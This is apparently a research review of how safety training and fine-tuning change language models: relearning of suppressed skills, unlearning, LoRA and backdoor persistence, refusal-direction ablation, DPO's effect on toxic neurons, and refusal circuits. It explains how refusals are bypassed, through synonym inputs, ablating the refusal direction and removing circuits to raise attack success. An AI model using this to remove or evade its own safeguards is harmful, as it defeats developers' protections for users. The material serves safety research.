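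The control makes the test fair, and if anything strict, because a model that can count b has a head start on counting a. But the advantage varies greatly. Where the old skill was only weakly relevant, which is where pruning had found the wrapper, the model needed two thirds as many steps as one that had never had the skill. This is evidence that some of the skill survived, but not that all of it was ready to use.

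When the researchers fine-tuned the compiled model at a very high learning rate, retraining did not restore its original attention pattern. The trained 3-million-weight model did recover after fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴, the highest rate used for it.

Two further experiments come closer to safety training, where the request stays the same and the desired answer changes. In most runs, every fine-tuning prompt asked for the count of b, so nothing in the data contradicted the old task. The researchers therefore also trained models to give the count of b when the prompt asked for a. Retraining restored the count of a about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning, and more quickly than in the control or in a model trained from scratch. Probes could also still read the old count.

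The other experiment imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training. Pretraining used three tokens that all meant "count". One occurred with all three letters, and the other two only with a. Fine-tuning on b used only the token that had occurred with all three letters. Afterwards the model could no longer count a when the prompt contained that token. With either of the other tokens it still counted a perfectly, as long as pretraining had included enough questions about b. This is a small-scale case of mismatched generalization, because the new behaviour depended on a particular feature of the prompt and the model could still use its old skill, without retraining, when the prompt lacked that feature.

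### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on ordinary English. They pretrained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with an instruction that listed features such as a twist, foreshadowing or a bad ending. The researchers then tried to stop the models from writing twists in three ways:

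- Filtering continued the training on stories without twists.
- Mix and match did the same, but also relabelled foreshadowing as "twist" in the instructions.
- Randomisation used only stories without twists, and added the "twist" label to some of them.

Finally, they retrained each model on stories that all had twists. A version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to recognise twists, judged the stories that the models wrote when the instruction asked for a twist. The control's pretraining data had contained no stories with twists.

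| Fine-tuning against twists | Learning rate | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Larger | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomisation | Larger | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match | Larger | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | Smaller | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation | Smaller | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match | Smaller | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
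| Control, never shown twists | n/a | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps of retraining, the share of stories with twists rose from 44 to 81 percent for the model trained on filtered data at the larger learning rate, and from 12 to 31 percent for the control. At the smaller learning rate, the filtered model was already writing twists in 69 percent of its stories before retraining. Much of the behaviour that retraining seemed to revive had therefore never gone away, because filtering leaves twists out of the data without teaching the model to do anything else when an instruction asks for one.

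Randomisation gives the fairer comparison, because both randomised models and the control started at 12 percent. The control had never seen a twist, so its 12 percent was probably mostly classifier error (the classifier was right on 92 percent of held-out stories). The randomised models had apparently almost stopped writing twists. After 30 steps they were at 56 and 44 percent, against 31 percent for the control, and after 300 steps they were at 69 and 81 percent, against 44. They relearned faster than the control, but the advantage was smaller than the filtered models' results suggest.

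The percentages are also rough. All but one match a whole number of stories out of 16, so each was probably calculated from about 16 stories, and a single story would move it by 6 points. That would explain why mix and match at the larger learning rate goes from 88 percent down to 50 and back up to 75. The models' loss on stories with twists, or how badly they predict the text, is a steadier measure. In the fine-tuned models it fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the control never reached.

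Probes on these models could still detect whether a story contained a twist. They were almost as accurate as before fine-tuning when the learning rate was small, and somewhat less accurate when it was larger. But recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so the probe results are weaker evidence about the suppressed skill than the retraining results.

### What fast relearning can prove

The wrapper account became influential in work on models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a passage from Jain and colleagues' abstract as an epigraph. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, relies on the same kind of inference. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

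Fast relearning is not enough to show that a skill survived. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on text with medical documents filtered out. When they fine-tuned these models on medical papers, the models caught up with an unfiltered model's loss on such papers after only about 0.1 million tokens. Some medical knowledge had probably got through the filter, and general knowledge of English and biology would have helped too. Someone who didn't know about the filtering might instead think that fine-tuning had revived a hidden skill.

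Slow relearning is just as ambiguous. When Glarou and Jaggi applied an unlearning method to the filtered models, these needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as models that had only been filtered. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image models with controls retrained without the unwanted images. The unlearned models recovered less than the control on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and more than the control on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The speed of relearning evidently depends both on what is left of a skill and on how hard the earlier training has made it to learn. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses relearning time as a measure of successful unlearning and trains models to lengthen it. Such a method could score well by making relearning difficult while some of the knowledge remains.

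Retraining on unrelated text distinguishes the two possibilities better, because the text cannot teach the missing skill. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to exclude knowledge related to biological threats. They compared these with unfiltered models in which they had suppressed the same knowledge by circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to scramble the model's internal activity on harmful text. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The suppressed knowledge must therefore have remained in the base model.

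The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, because the two groups measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialised facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, which a model can lower partly by picking up their vocabulary and style.

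### From changed weights to a frozen base model

The old count, like the box-tracking circuit, survived training that could change every weight. Removing a whole adapter always restores the base model, so the equivalent of Jain and colleagues' pruning test would be to remove only a small part of the adapter and see whether the old behaviour returns. Probes and retraining can be applied to adapters more directly, as long as the adapter stays on.

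The shortcut carries over less well to safety training. A model that counts b by counting a and adding one has to keep counting a, so we would expect that count to survive, but a model can refuse a harmful request without working out any part of the answer. The randomised twist models and the runs that trained a wrong answer to the old question are better analogies, and in both the old skill came back faster than in the controls. Jain, Lubana and colleagues later studied safety training itself in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024).

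Learning rates do not transfer directly from full fine-tuning to LoRA either. Low rates preserved the old computation best in the counting models, but *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found that LoRA seems to need a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The same rate also has a different effect in the two methods, because LoRA applies it to the low-rank matrices A and B instead of the full weight matrix.

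More direct evidence about adapters comes from backdoors, behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. According to Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors less well with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They attribute this mainly to the weakness and direction of LoRA's updates, and not to their low rank. For a single layer that classifies inputs, their analysis gives a condition under which the adapter overrides the backdoor:

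α/r > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] · [σ(W₀) / σ(BA)]

Here σ is the strength of a matrix's strongest direction. ρ_bd is how strongly the poisoned weights favour the planted answer when the trigger is present, ρ_cl is how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer on clean inputs, and ρ_tr is how far the trigger can disturb the adapter's preference for the correct answer. Each ρ is a share of the largest possible value, and ρ_cl must exceed ρ_tr. In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen measured, σ(BA) was far smaller than σ(W₀), so ordinary LoRA rarely met the condition.

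Even when the condition holds, the planted route remains in W₀ and the adapter only outweighs it, as in the toy layer where the adapter added 3h to the refusal score. But clean fine-tuning data never contain the trigger, whereas a safety adapter does train on harmful requests. The trigger is therefore more like the kinds of harmful request that the safety adapter's training data leave out.

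## How safety training separates harmful from harmless requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain and colleagues gave a model about the size of the letter-counting models an artificial version of safety training and examined how its weights changed. They concluded that training makes a small change to the weights that mainly affects how the model processes unsafe inputs. When an input doesn't trigger this change, the model processes it much as it did before training and answers it.

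### A language in which safety depends on the combination

Whether a request is harmful can depend on how its words are combined. The word "design" is harmless in "design a bicycle" but not in "design a bomb", and "bomb" is harmless in a question about the history of bombs. Jain and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial language. Each input consists of two operations and a string of 15 to 25 symbols. Each operation replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table, and the correct answer is the string after both operations.

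The strings come from a formal grammar with mostly safe and mostly unsafe branches. Of the ten operations used in safety training, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and six are safe only on strings from the mostly safe branches. An input counts as unsafe if both of its operations are unsafe for its string. The model refuses by giving one fixed symbol at every position of the answer.

The model had six layers and about 3 million weights, and had already learned to carry out the operations. Jain and colleagues trained it for another 10,000 steps with SFT, DPO or unlearning. The preferred answer was a refusal for an unsafe input and the correct string for a safe one. DPO and unlearning also used a rejected answer, with these roles reversed. Their version of unlearning minimises

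L = ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻)

where ℓ is the usual training loss, which is low when the model finds an answer probable, y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and γ is a small constant. Training therefore pushes down the probability of the harmful answer directly.

All three methods worked on ordinary inputs. The models were at least 98.6 percent accurate on safe inputs and at least 99.6 percent accurate at refusing unsafe ones.

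### Output directions that the old weights do not use

Jain and colleagues looked for the change mainly in the MLP layers. The first matrix in each layer expands the 192 numbers of the residual stream into 768, one for each neuron, and the second shrinks them back to 192. Let W be the first matrix before safety training and ΔW the change that training makes to it. For an input x, after safety training, the matrix outputs Wx + ΔWx, the same kind of sum as in an adapted layer.

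A matrix can have two null spaces. For example, take the matrix that turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₁, x₂, 0). Its output doesn't depend on x₃, so the third input direction is in its ordinary null space, the kind described earlier for the adapter's matrix A. Its third output is always zero, so the third output direction is in its left null space. An update that adds a harmfulness signal only to the third output leaves the other two unchanged, and later layers can read the signal without confusing it with anything the old matrix produces.

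Jain and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the main output directions of ΔW, the change that safety training made to a weight matrix W. Most of these directions lay largely outside the space of outputs that W could already produce. As a control, they gave another copy of the model more training in following instructions, without refusals, and its update overlapped much more with W's output directions.

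This control matters because the outputs of a matrix with 192 inputs can span at most 192 of 768 dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 75 percent of its squared length in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 576. The pattern also appeared in the second matrix, which has fewer outputs than inputs and so may have no unused output dimensions. The matrix's shape is a less likely explanation there, although its "null space" is only approximate. Jain and colleagues counted a direction as unused if it was among the weakest ones that together account for the last 1 percent of the matrix's squared strength.

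To find which inputs ΔW responds to, they then scaled every input x to the same length and computed σᵢ(vᵢ · x) for each of ΔW's main input directions vᵢ, where σᵢ is the direction's strength. The result was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. The contrast was sharper with DPO than with SFT, and at the larger of two learning rates. An unsafe input therefore triggers ΔW, which adds a component that W rarely or never produces. The difference between the model's activity before and after safety training grows from layer to layer for unsafe inputs, but not for safe ones.

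ΔWx cannot cancel Wx because it is nearly at right angles to anything W can output. The old output is still present in the sum, but the old computation may not survive the next step. Each neuron applies GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. Suppose that Wx is (1, 1) and ΔWx is (3, −3), which are at right angles. Their sum is (4, −2), which GELU turns into roughly (4, 0), so the update has reduced the second neuron's output to nearly zero. The update may therefore partly suppress the old computation on inputs that trigger ΔW, while leaving it almost unchanged on other inputs.

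### Separate clusters, in the small model and in Llama

If ΔW affects only unsafe inputs, the model's activity on safe and unsafe inputs should form separate clusters. Jain and colleagues measured this with

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

where a(x) is the activity of an MLP layer on input x, and μ_U and μ_S are the average activities on unsafe and safe inputs. A positive τ means that the input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, the average τ was clearly positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers.

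The signs alone are weak evidence, since any two groups with different averages tend to produce them. The size of the gap is more informative, and it was larger for DPO and unlearning than for SFT. But the gap could also grow just because activity became stronger overall, so Jain and colleagues computed the ratio of the variation between clusters to the variation within them. This ratio also rose with training. The unsafe cluster changed shape as well. Its strongest direction accounted for 62 percent of the sum of the singular values of its covariance matrix, compared with 12 percent for the safe cluster.

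The researchers repeated the clustering test on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, comparing each pretrained model with its chat version. They wrote about 50 instructions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, each combining an action with an object, such as "compose music" or "steal money". They report the separation only as curves of average τ for each layer, with no summary number. In the chat models, the curves for safe and unsafe instructions moved apart, while pretrained Llama-2 7B showed no such clusters. The gap widened steadily as the researchers moved the weights of pretrained Llama-2 7B gradually towards those of the chat version, and then somewhat beyond.

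This is weaker evidence than the small model provides. Meta did not officially release an instruction-trained version of Llama-2 without safety training, so the clusters could partly reflect instruction training. Many of the unsafe instructions also contain a verb that is suspicious on its own, such as "steal", so they don't test whether Llama responds to the combination of the verb and the rest of the instruction.

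*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* seems to contradict the clustering result. The study measured how much the main directions of models' activity overlapped between mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each set. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with mathematics than with each other, so the researchers concluded that safety is not linearly separable.

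Two groups can share all their main directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose one group consists of points (z, 1) and the other of points (z, −1), with z varying widely in both. Both groups span the same plane, so their directions overlap completely, yet the sign of the second number always separates them. Jain and colleagues measured the distance between clusters, which the overlap test does not measure. However, overlap in the main directions is evidence against the stronger idea that a model processes harmful requests in a separate region, which a developer could protect or remove without affecting anything else.

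### Inputs that do not trigger the change

If this mechanism is correct, the model should answer an unsafe input that produces internal activity similar to a safe input's. Jain and colleagues tested this with unusual inputs in their artificial language. Some combined safe and unsafe elements, and others used an operation that was left out of safety training but was an exact synonym of one that was included. The table shows how accurately each model carried out the operations after training at the larger learning rate.

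| Method | Ordinary unsafe input | One safe and one unsafe operation | String of mixed type | Unfamiliar synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| SFT | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |

On ordinary unsafe inputs, the SFT model scored 99.8 percent for refusing and 51.6 percent for carrying out the operations, so the two scores can't describe the same answers. The second score may have come from giving the model the correct earlier symbols and asking for the next one. The table is still useful for comparing one kind of input with another.

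The synonym is the clearest test because it doesn't change what the model is asked to do. An input with mixed elements, by contrast, is only partly unsafe, and the language has no rule for whether the model should refuse it. With the synonym, the DPO model's accuracy rose from 11.8 to 96.1 percent. The model had evidently learned to refuse particular forms of input but could still do the tasks it was refusing.

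For inputs that got past the refusal, activity was closer to the safe cluster, and ΔW responded about as weakly as it did to safe inputs. This fits a missing trigger better than a refusal signal outweighed by the old route, even for the mixed inputs, where answering and refusing might have conflicted. However, Jain and colleagues analyzed only successful attempts, and their evidence is correlational, since they did not restore the missing output of ΔW to see whether the refusal came back.

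They did scale the whole update, using weights W + αΔW with α from 0 to 1.5. Values above 1 made the SFT model refuse more of the unusual inputs with little loss on safe ones, but didn't help the DPO and unlearning models. A larger α can make a weak response sufficient, just as the toy adapter could catch the disguised request by adding more than 9.5h. Restoring refusal by raising α therefore doesn't show that the original update responded strongly to the request.

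Safety training also made the score of the most likely output symbol less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. This is unsurprising, since every unsafe input has the same correct response. The lower sensitivity for unsafe inputs should make a refusal harder to overturn with tiny changes, but it offers no protection against an input that is far from the training examples.

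### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Evidence that old components survive in a model of natural language comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million weights, produce less toxic text. A neuron in one of its MLP layers computes

mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x)

and adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. The key vector kᵢ determines what the neuron responds to, and the value vector vᵢ determines what it writes.

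Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments, then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted insults or swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

DPO reduced the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The toxic neurons kept almost the same key and value vectors, but they activated less because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger them. Much of the shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive. GELU gives these neurons slightly negative activations, so they write in the direction opposite to their value vectors. Training had moved those value vectors opposite to the shift, so the change in what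 the neurons wrote added to the shift.

When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly, toxicity returned to 0.458. This shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by avoiding them. Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO spreads small changes across the model because it penalises departures from the original, whereas the wrappers in the counting experiments were more localised.

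Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, co-wrote. In each pretrained model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through those neurons, this change should have reproduced most of its effect.

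| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes spread across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. The first group included neurons that push against toxicity, which DPO had strengthened. Patching in the new activations of that whole group reproduced about 85 percent of DPO's effect in Llama and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is limited evidence for Yang and colleagues' account, because they had selected the neurons for having moved in the right direction. Their better evidence is that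 they could imitate DPO without training. In Llama, adjusting 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, according to whether they pushed towards or against toxicity, reduced the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, though the match with real Wikipedia text became somewhat worse.

Yang and colleagues' explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity is better supported because they measured the toxic neurons' contribution directly, including in the model that Lee and colleagues had used. The earlier finding that the neurons remain in place still holds, and Yang and colleagues also found that DPO barely changed the value vectors. They concluded that harmful capabilities are only "thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back, but they inferred this from how widely the changes are spread. Neither study involved refusal, which requires a model to replace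 its whole answer, while it can avoid a swear word by choosing a different next word.

### What should carry over to adapters

None of these three studies reports using an adapter, but an adapter could make the selective change that Jain and colleagues found. The weight change ΔW had its main effect through a few input directions, and a rank-16 adapter can respond to 16. Such an adapter could miss unusual unsafe requests in the same way.

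The change may be in a different part of the model. Developers can attach adapters to the attention matrices alone. The MLP weights then can't change, and the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests has to come from attention. An adapter on the MLP matrices could put its output in directions that the base model doesn't use, but the LoRA formula doesn't require this.

A low-rank update may also be enough to produce the shift that Lee and colleagues found. Many value vectors moved in roughly the same direction, and if they had all moved in exactly the same direction, the change to each layer's second MLP matrix would have had rank one. A similar shift from an adapter would reach every neuron in later layers through the residual stream, so the widespread activation changes that Yang and colleagues measured don't require training every weight.

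The tiny size of the weight changes is less likely to carry over to safety adapters. Both toxicity studies found that DPO left individual vectors almost unchanged, and Lee and colleagues attributed this to the penalty for departing from the original model. SFT on refusals usually has no such penalty, and the work on intruder dimensions found that LoRA often concentrates its update in a few strong directions. A safety adapter may therefore disturb the original model's computation more than DPO did in these studies.

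## The refusal that base models already show

An adapter can strengthen a refusal circuit only if the base model has one. Experiments since 2024 have found that many base models refuse some harmful requests. Researchers used to assume that base models had no refusal circuit, because pretraining only teaches a model to continue text. They still disagree about whether safety training builds on the base model's refusal or largely replaces it.

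### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) defines a model's refusal direction as the difference between its average residual-stream activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations of aligned models mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

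If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces the activity x at every layer and token with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x)r̂

Addition uses the unscaled difference and applies it at a single layer. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute candidate directions at every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on separate requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95 to 1 percent, while scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

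The "refusal direction" is named for what happens when someone manipulates it. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger", which would then lead the model to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes later work that supports this distinction. Researchers have found families of directions that control refusal, and have separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the request, from a refusal direction, measured just after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

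Arditi and colleagues suggested that base models are in this position. They took the refusal directions of four aligned models and measured how closely the corresponding base models' activations matched them. The match was close on harmful requests and poor on harmless ones, much as in the aligned models. They concluded that the direction exists before safety training, and that the training then connects it to refusal.

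They also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests. They had tested the models with bare requests, which a base model may continue with another question instead of an answer. Base models can refuse when the request is presented as part of a conversation.

### Refusals without safety training

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests in a dialogue format to the base and chat versions of three models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat models 90 percent. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some refusals.

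The researchers then computed a refusal direction from each version of each model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either version's direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent and made it start refusing harmless requests too. Removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had mainly strengthened a mechanism these two base models already used.

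LLaMA 1 7B was the exception. Its web data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can hardly have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. They were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising refusals of its chat version, Vicuna. Adding the base model's direction often produced "incompetent" refusals, in which the model claimed that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out.

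In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Vicuna's training therefore seems to have built a largely new refusal mechanism. However, LLaMA 1 also gave poorer answers in general, so its difference from Qwen and Gemma may reflect its weaker abilities as well as its older data.

### Whether newer base models are "pure"

Critics doubted that Qwen and Gemma were strictly base models. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, the model's pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions with answers, which earlier Qwen models had also used. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which might raise refusals by removing examples of people complying with harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. If a company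 puts refusals into the pretraining data, the base model has in effect already had some safety training.

Pythia-12B is a cleaner case because its pretraining data are public. It refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. When the dialogue began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence. Ordinary online text may be enough to teach a model to refuse, since people often write that they are sorry but can't help. Because the refusal rate depended so heavily on the opening, a single rate is a poor measure of a base model. Without a refusal rate for harmless requests under the same opening, it is unclear whether Pythia was responding to harm or refusing almost everything.

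Another openly documented base model, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, rarely refused harmful requests. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested successive versions of the model on 60 such requests. Removing the base version's refusal direction had almost no effect. From the SFT version onwards, the model refused nearly every request, and removing the direction reduced refusals. Small size alone probably does not explain why the base version rarely refused, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B has half as many parameters and does refuse. But the base version had so few refusals to reduce that the test would have missed any signal of harm that the model had but did not use.

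A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers without refusing often. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the base version of the later OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, and the final instruction-trained version to 3.9 percent. The other 61 percent of the base model's answers may include rambling and changes of subject as well as refusals.

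Two experiments show that pretraining data can influence safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text and tested the models before any fine-tuning. Attempts to elicit harmful text succeeded 9.89 percent of the time after ordinary pretraining, but only 2.92 and 1.01 percent of the time with two versions of the method. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six copies of a model, each given different data in the final part of pretraining. After SFT, all six refused about equally often. The same DPO training then made their behavior diverge, and the copy given data about safety refused harmful requests most consistently. By analogy, the same safety adapter might work differently on two base models that refuse equally often before adapter training.

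Some base models can also refuse the right requests after very little prompting. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with prompts that contained a few sample answers, one of them a refusal, but not the requests they answered. The models handled harmless and unsafe requests about as well as they did when the prompt also included the sample requests.

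In a related experiment, the same researchers trained models on answers alone, including refusals. With enough data, these models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals. The training data did not pair any request with a refusal, so the models probably learned much of the connection between the two in pretraining. They may have learned some of it from the refusals, which often mention the harm in question. The doubts about purity also apply to Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2, which are both recent models.

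### Whether training keeps the old direction

Safety training may replace a base model's way of refusing even if the base model refuses often. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that post-training changes the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the aligned model's.

Du and colleagues tested whether the base direction still worked in the aligned models by removing it from the models' activity on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones. They did the same with each aligned model's own direction. The table shows the share of requests the aligned models refused.

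| Aligned model | Harmful, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, no change | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, removing it cut the aligned model's refusals from 85 to 13 percent, almost as much as removing the aligned model's own direction did. Most of the aligned Qwen model's refusals therefore depended on a direction that the base model already had. This suggests that the transfer worked in Qwen, although Du and colleagues considered it unsuccessful there too.

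The Llama comparison is weaker than it looks. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each model. They read the base model's direction at the fourth token from the end of the prompt and the aligned model's at the last token. In the short dialogue format they used for the base model, the fourth token from the end is probably the last token of the request. If harmfulness appears at the request and refusal after it, the base model's direction may represent harmfulness, while the aligned model's may represent refusal. Removing the base model's direction also had little effect in the base model itself, lowering refusals only from 21 to 17 percent, so its failure in the aligned model is unsurprising.

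Du and colleagues' evidence is stronger for Gemma, because there they read both directions at the same layer and token. Kissane and colleagues had used the same Gemma and Qwen models but moved directions from the chat model to the base model, which Du and colleagues agree works. The two findings are compatible, as a small example shows.

Suppose the relevant activity consists of two numbers. A harmless request produces (0, 0) in both models, while a harmful one produces (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 1) in the aligned model. The base model refuses when the first number exceeds 0.6. The aligned model refuses when the second exceeds 0.5, regardless of the first. Training has completely replaced the mechanism but left the old signal in place. The two models' refusal directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

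| Change | Resulting activity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Add the aligned model's direction to the base model, harmless request | (1, 1) | Refuses |
| Remove the aligned model's direction from the base model, harmful request | (0.5, −0.5) | Does not refuse |
| Add the base model's direction to the aligned model, harmless request | (1, 0) | Does not refuse |
| Remove the base model's direction from the aligned model, harmful request | (0, 1) | Refuses |

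The aligned model's direction works in the base model even though the two models refuse by different mechanisms. The direction is a difference between average activations, so it includes every signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, whether or not the model uses that signal to refuse. Kissane and colleagues' success in transferring the direction from chat to base models therefore doesn't show that training strengthened the base model's refusal mechanism.

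Moving the base model's refusal direction into the aligned model is a better test, because it shows whether the aligned model still depends on it. The aligned Qwen model relies heavily on the base model's direction, while the aligned Gemma model relies mostly on something else. Neither group studied adapters, but the same comparison is possible with an adapter in place.

### Searching for a refusal circuit with masks

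A refusal direction describes a model's activity but doesn't identify the components that produce it. Yu and colleagues searched for these components in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The main text presents all three as base models, but the appendices list the Mistral model as the instruction-trained version, so only the Llama and Qwen results are evidence about base models.

Each MLP layer in these models has three weight matrices, and the researchers treated every row of each matrix as a separate unit. Llama-3-8B has about a million such units. The search gives each unit a score q and switches the unit on if q is above zero. Training changes only the scores, not the model's weights. Because an on/off switch has no useful gradient, the search computes gradients as if each unit were partly on, by an amount σ(q) between 0 and 1.

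The search minimises

L = ℓ(refusal | circuit alone) + ℓ(harmful answer | circuit removed) + 0.05S

Here ℓ is the usual training loss. The first term favours a set of units that can produce a refusal when all other MLP units are off. The second favours a set that, when turned off, leaves the remaining units producing a harmful answer. S sums the average σ(q) in each matrix, which favours a small circuit. Attention heads stay on throughout.

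Yu and colleagues trained the scores for 50 steps on 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then took the highest-scoring units as the circuit. This gave 10,376 units in Llama, 9,972 in Qwen and 7,677 in Mistral, less than 1 percent of the total in each model. In each model, the lowest score among the chosen units was between 0.47 and 0.50, but any unit with a score above zero had been on during training. The circuits they tested may therefore have been much smaller than the sets of units they had trained to produce refusals.

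With all MLP units outside the circuits turned off, the models refused 100 percent of harmful requests from BeaverTails, a dataset that the search had not used. The intact models had refused 48.0, 35.2 and 15.6 percent, and with the circuits removed they refused none. The appendices describe this as a test on 50 requests. With 50 requests, a circuit that failed 5 percent of the time would still have about an 8 percent chance of a perfect score.

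In a larger test with 159 requests from HarmBench, Yu and colleagues compared removing each circuit from the model with removing the same number of random units from each matrix.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| | Refusals | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
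| | Refusals | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Attack success | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |
| | Refusals | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |

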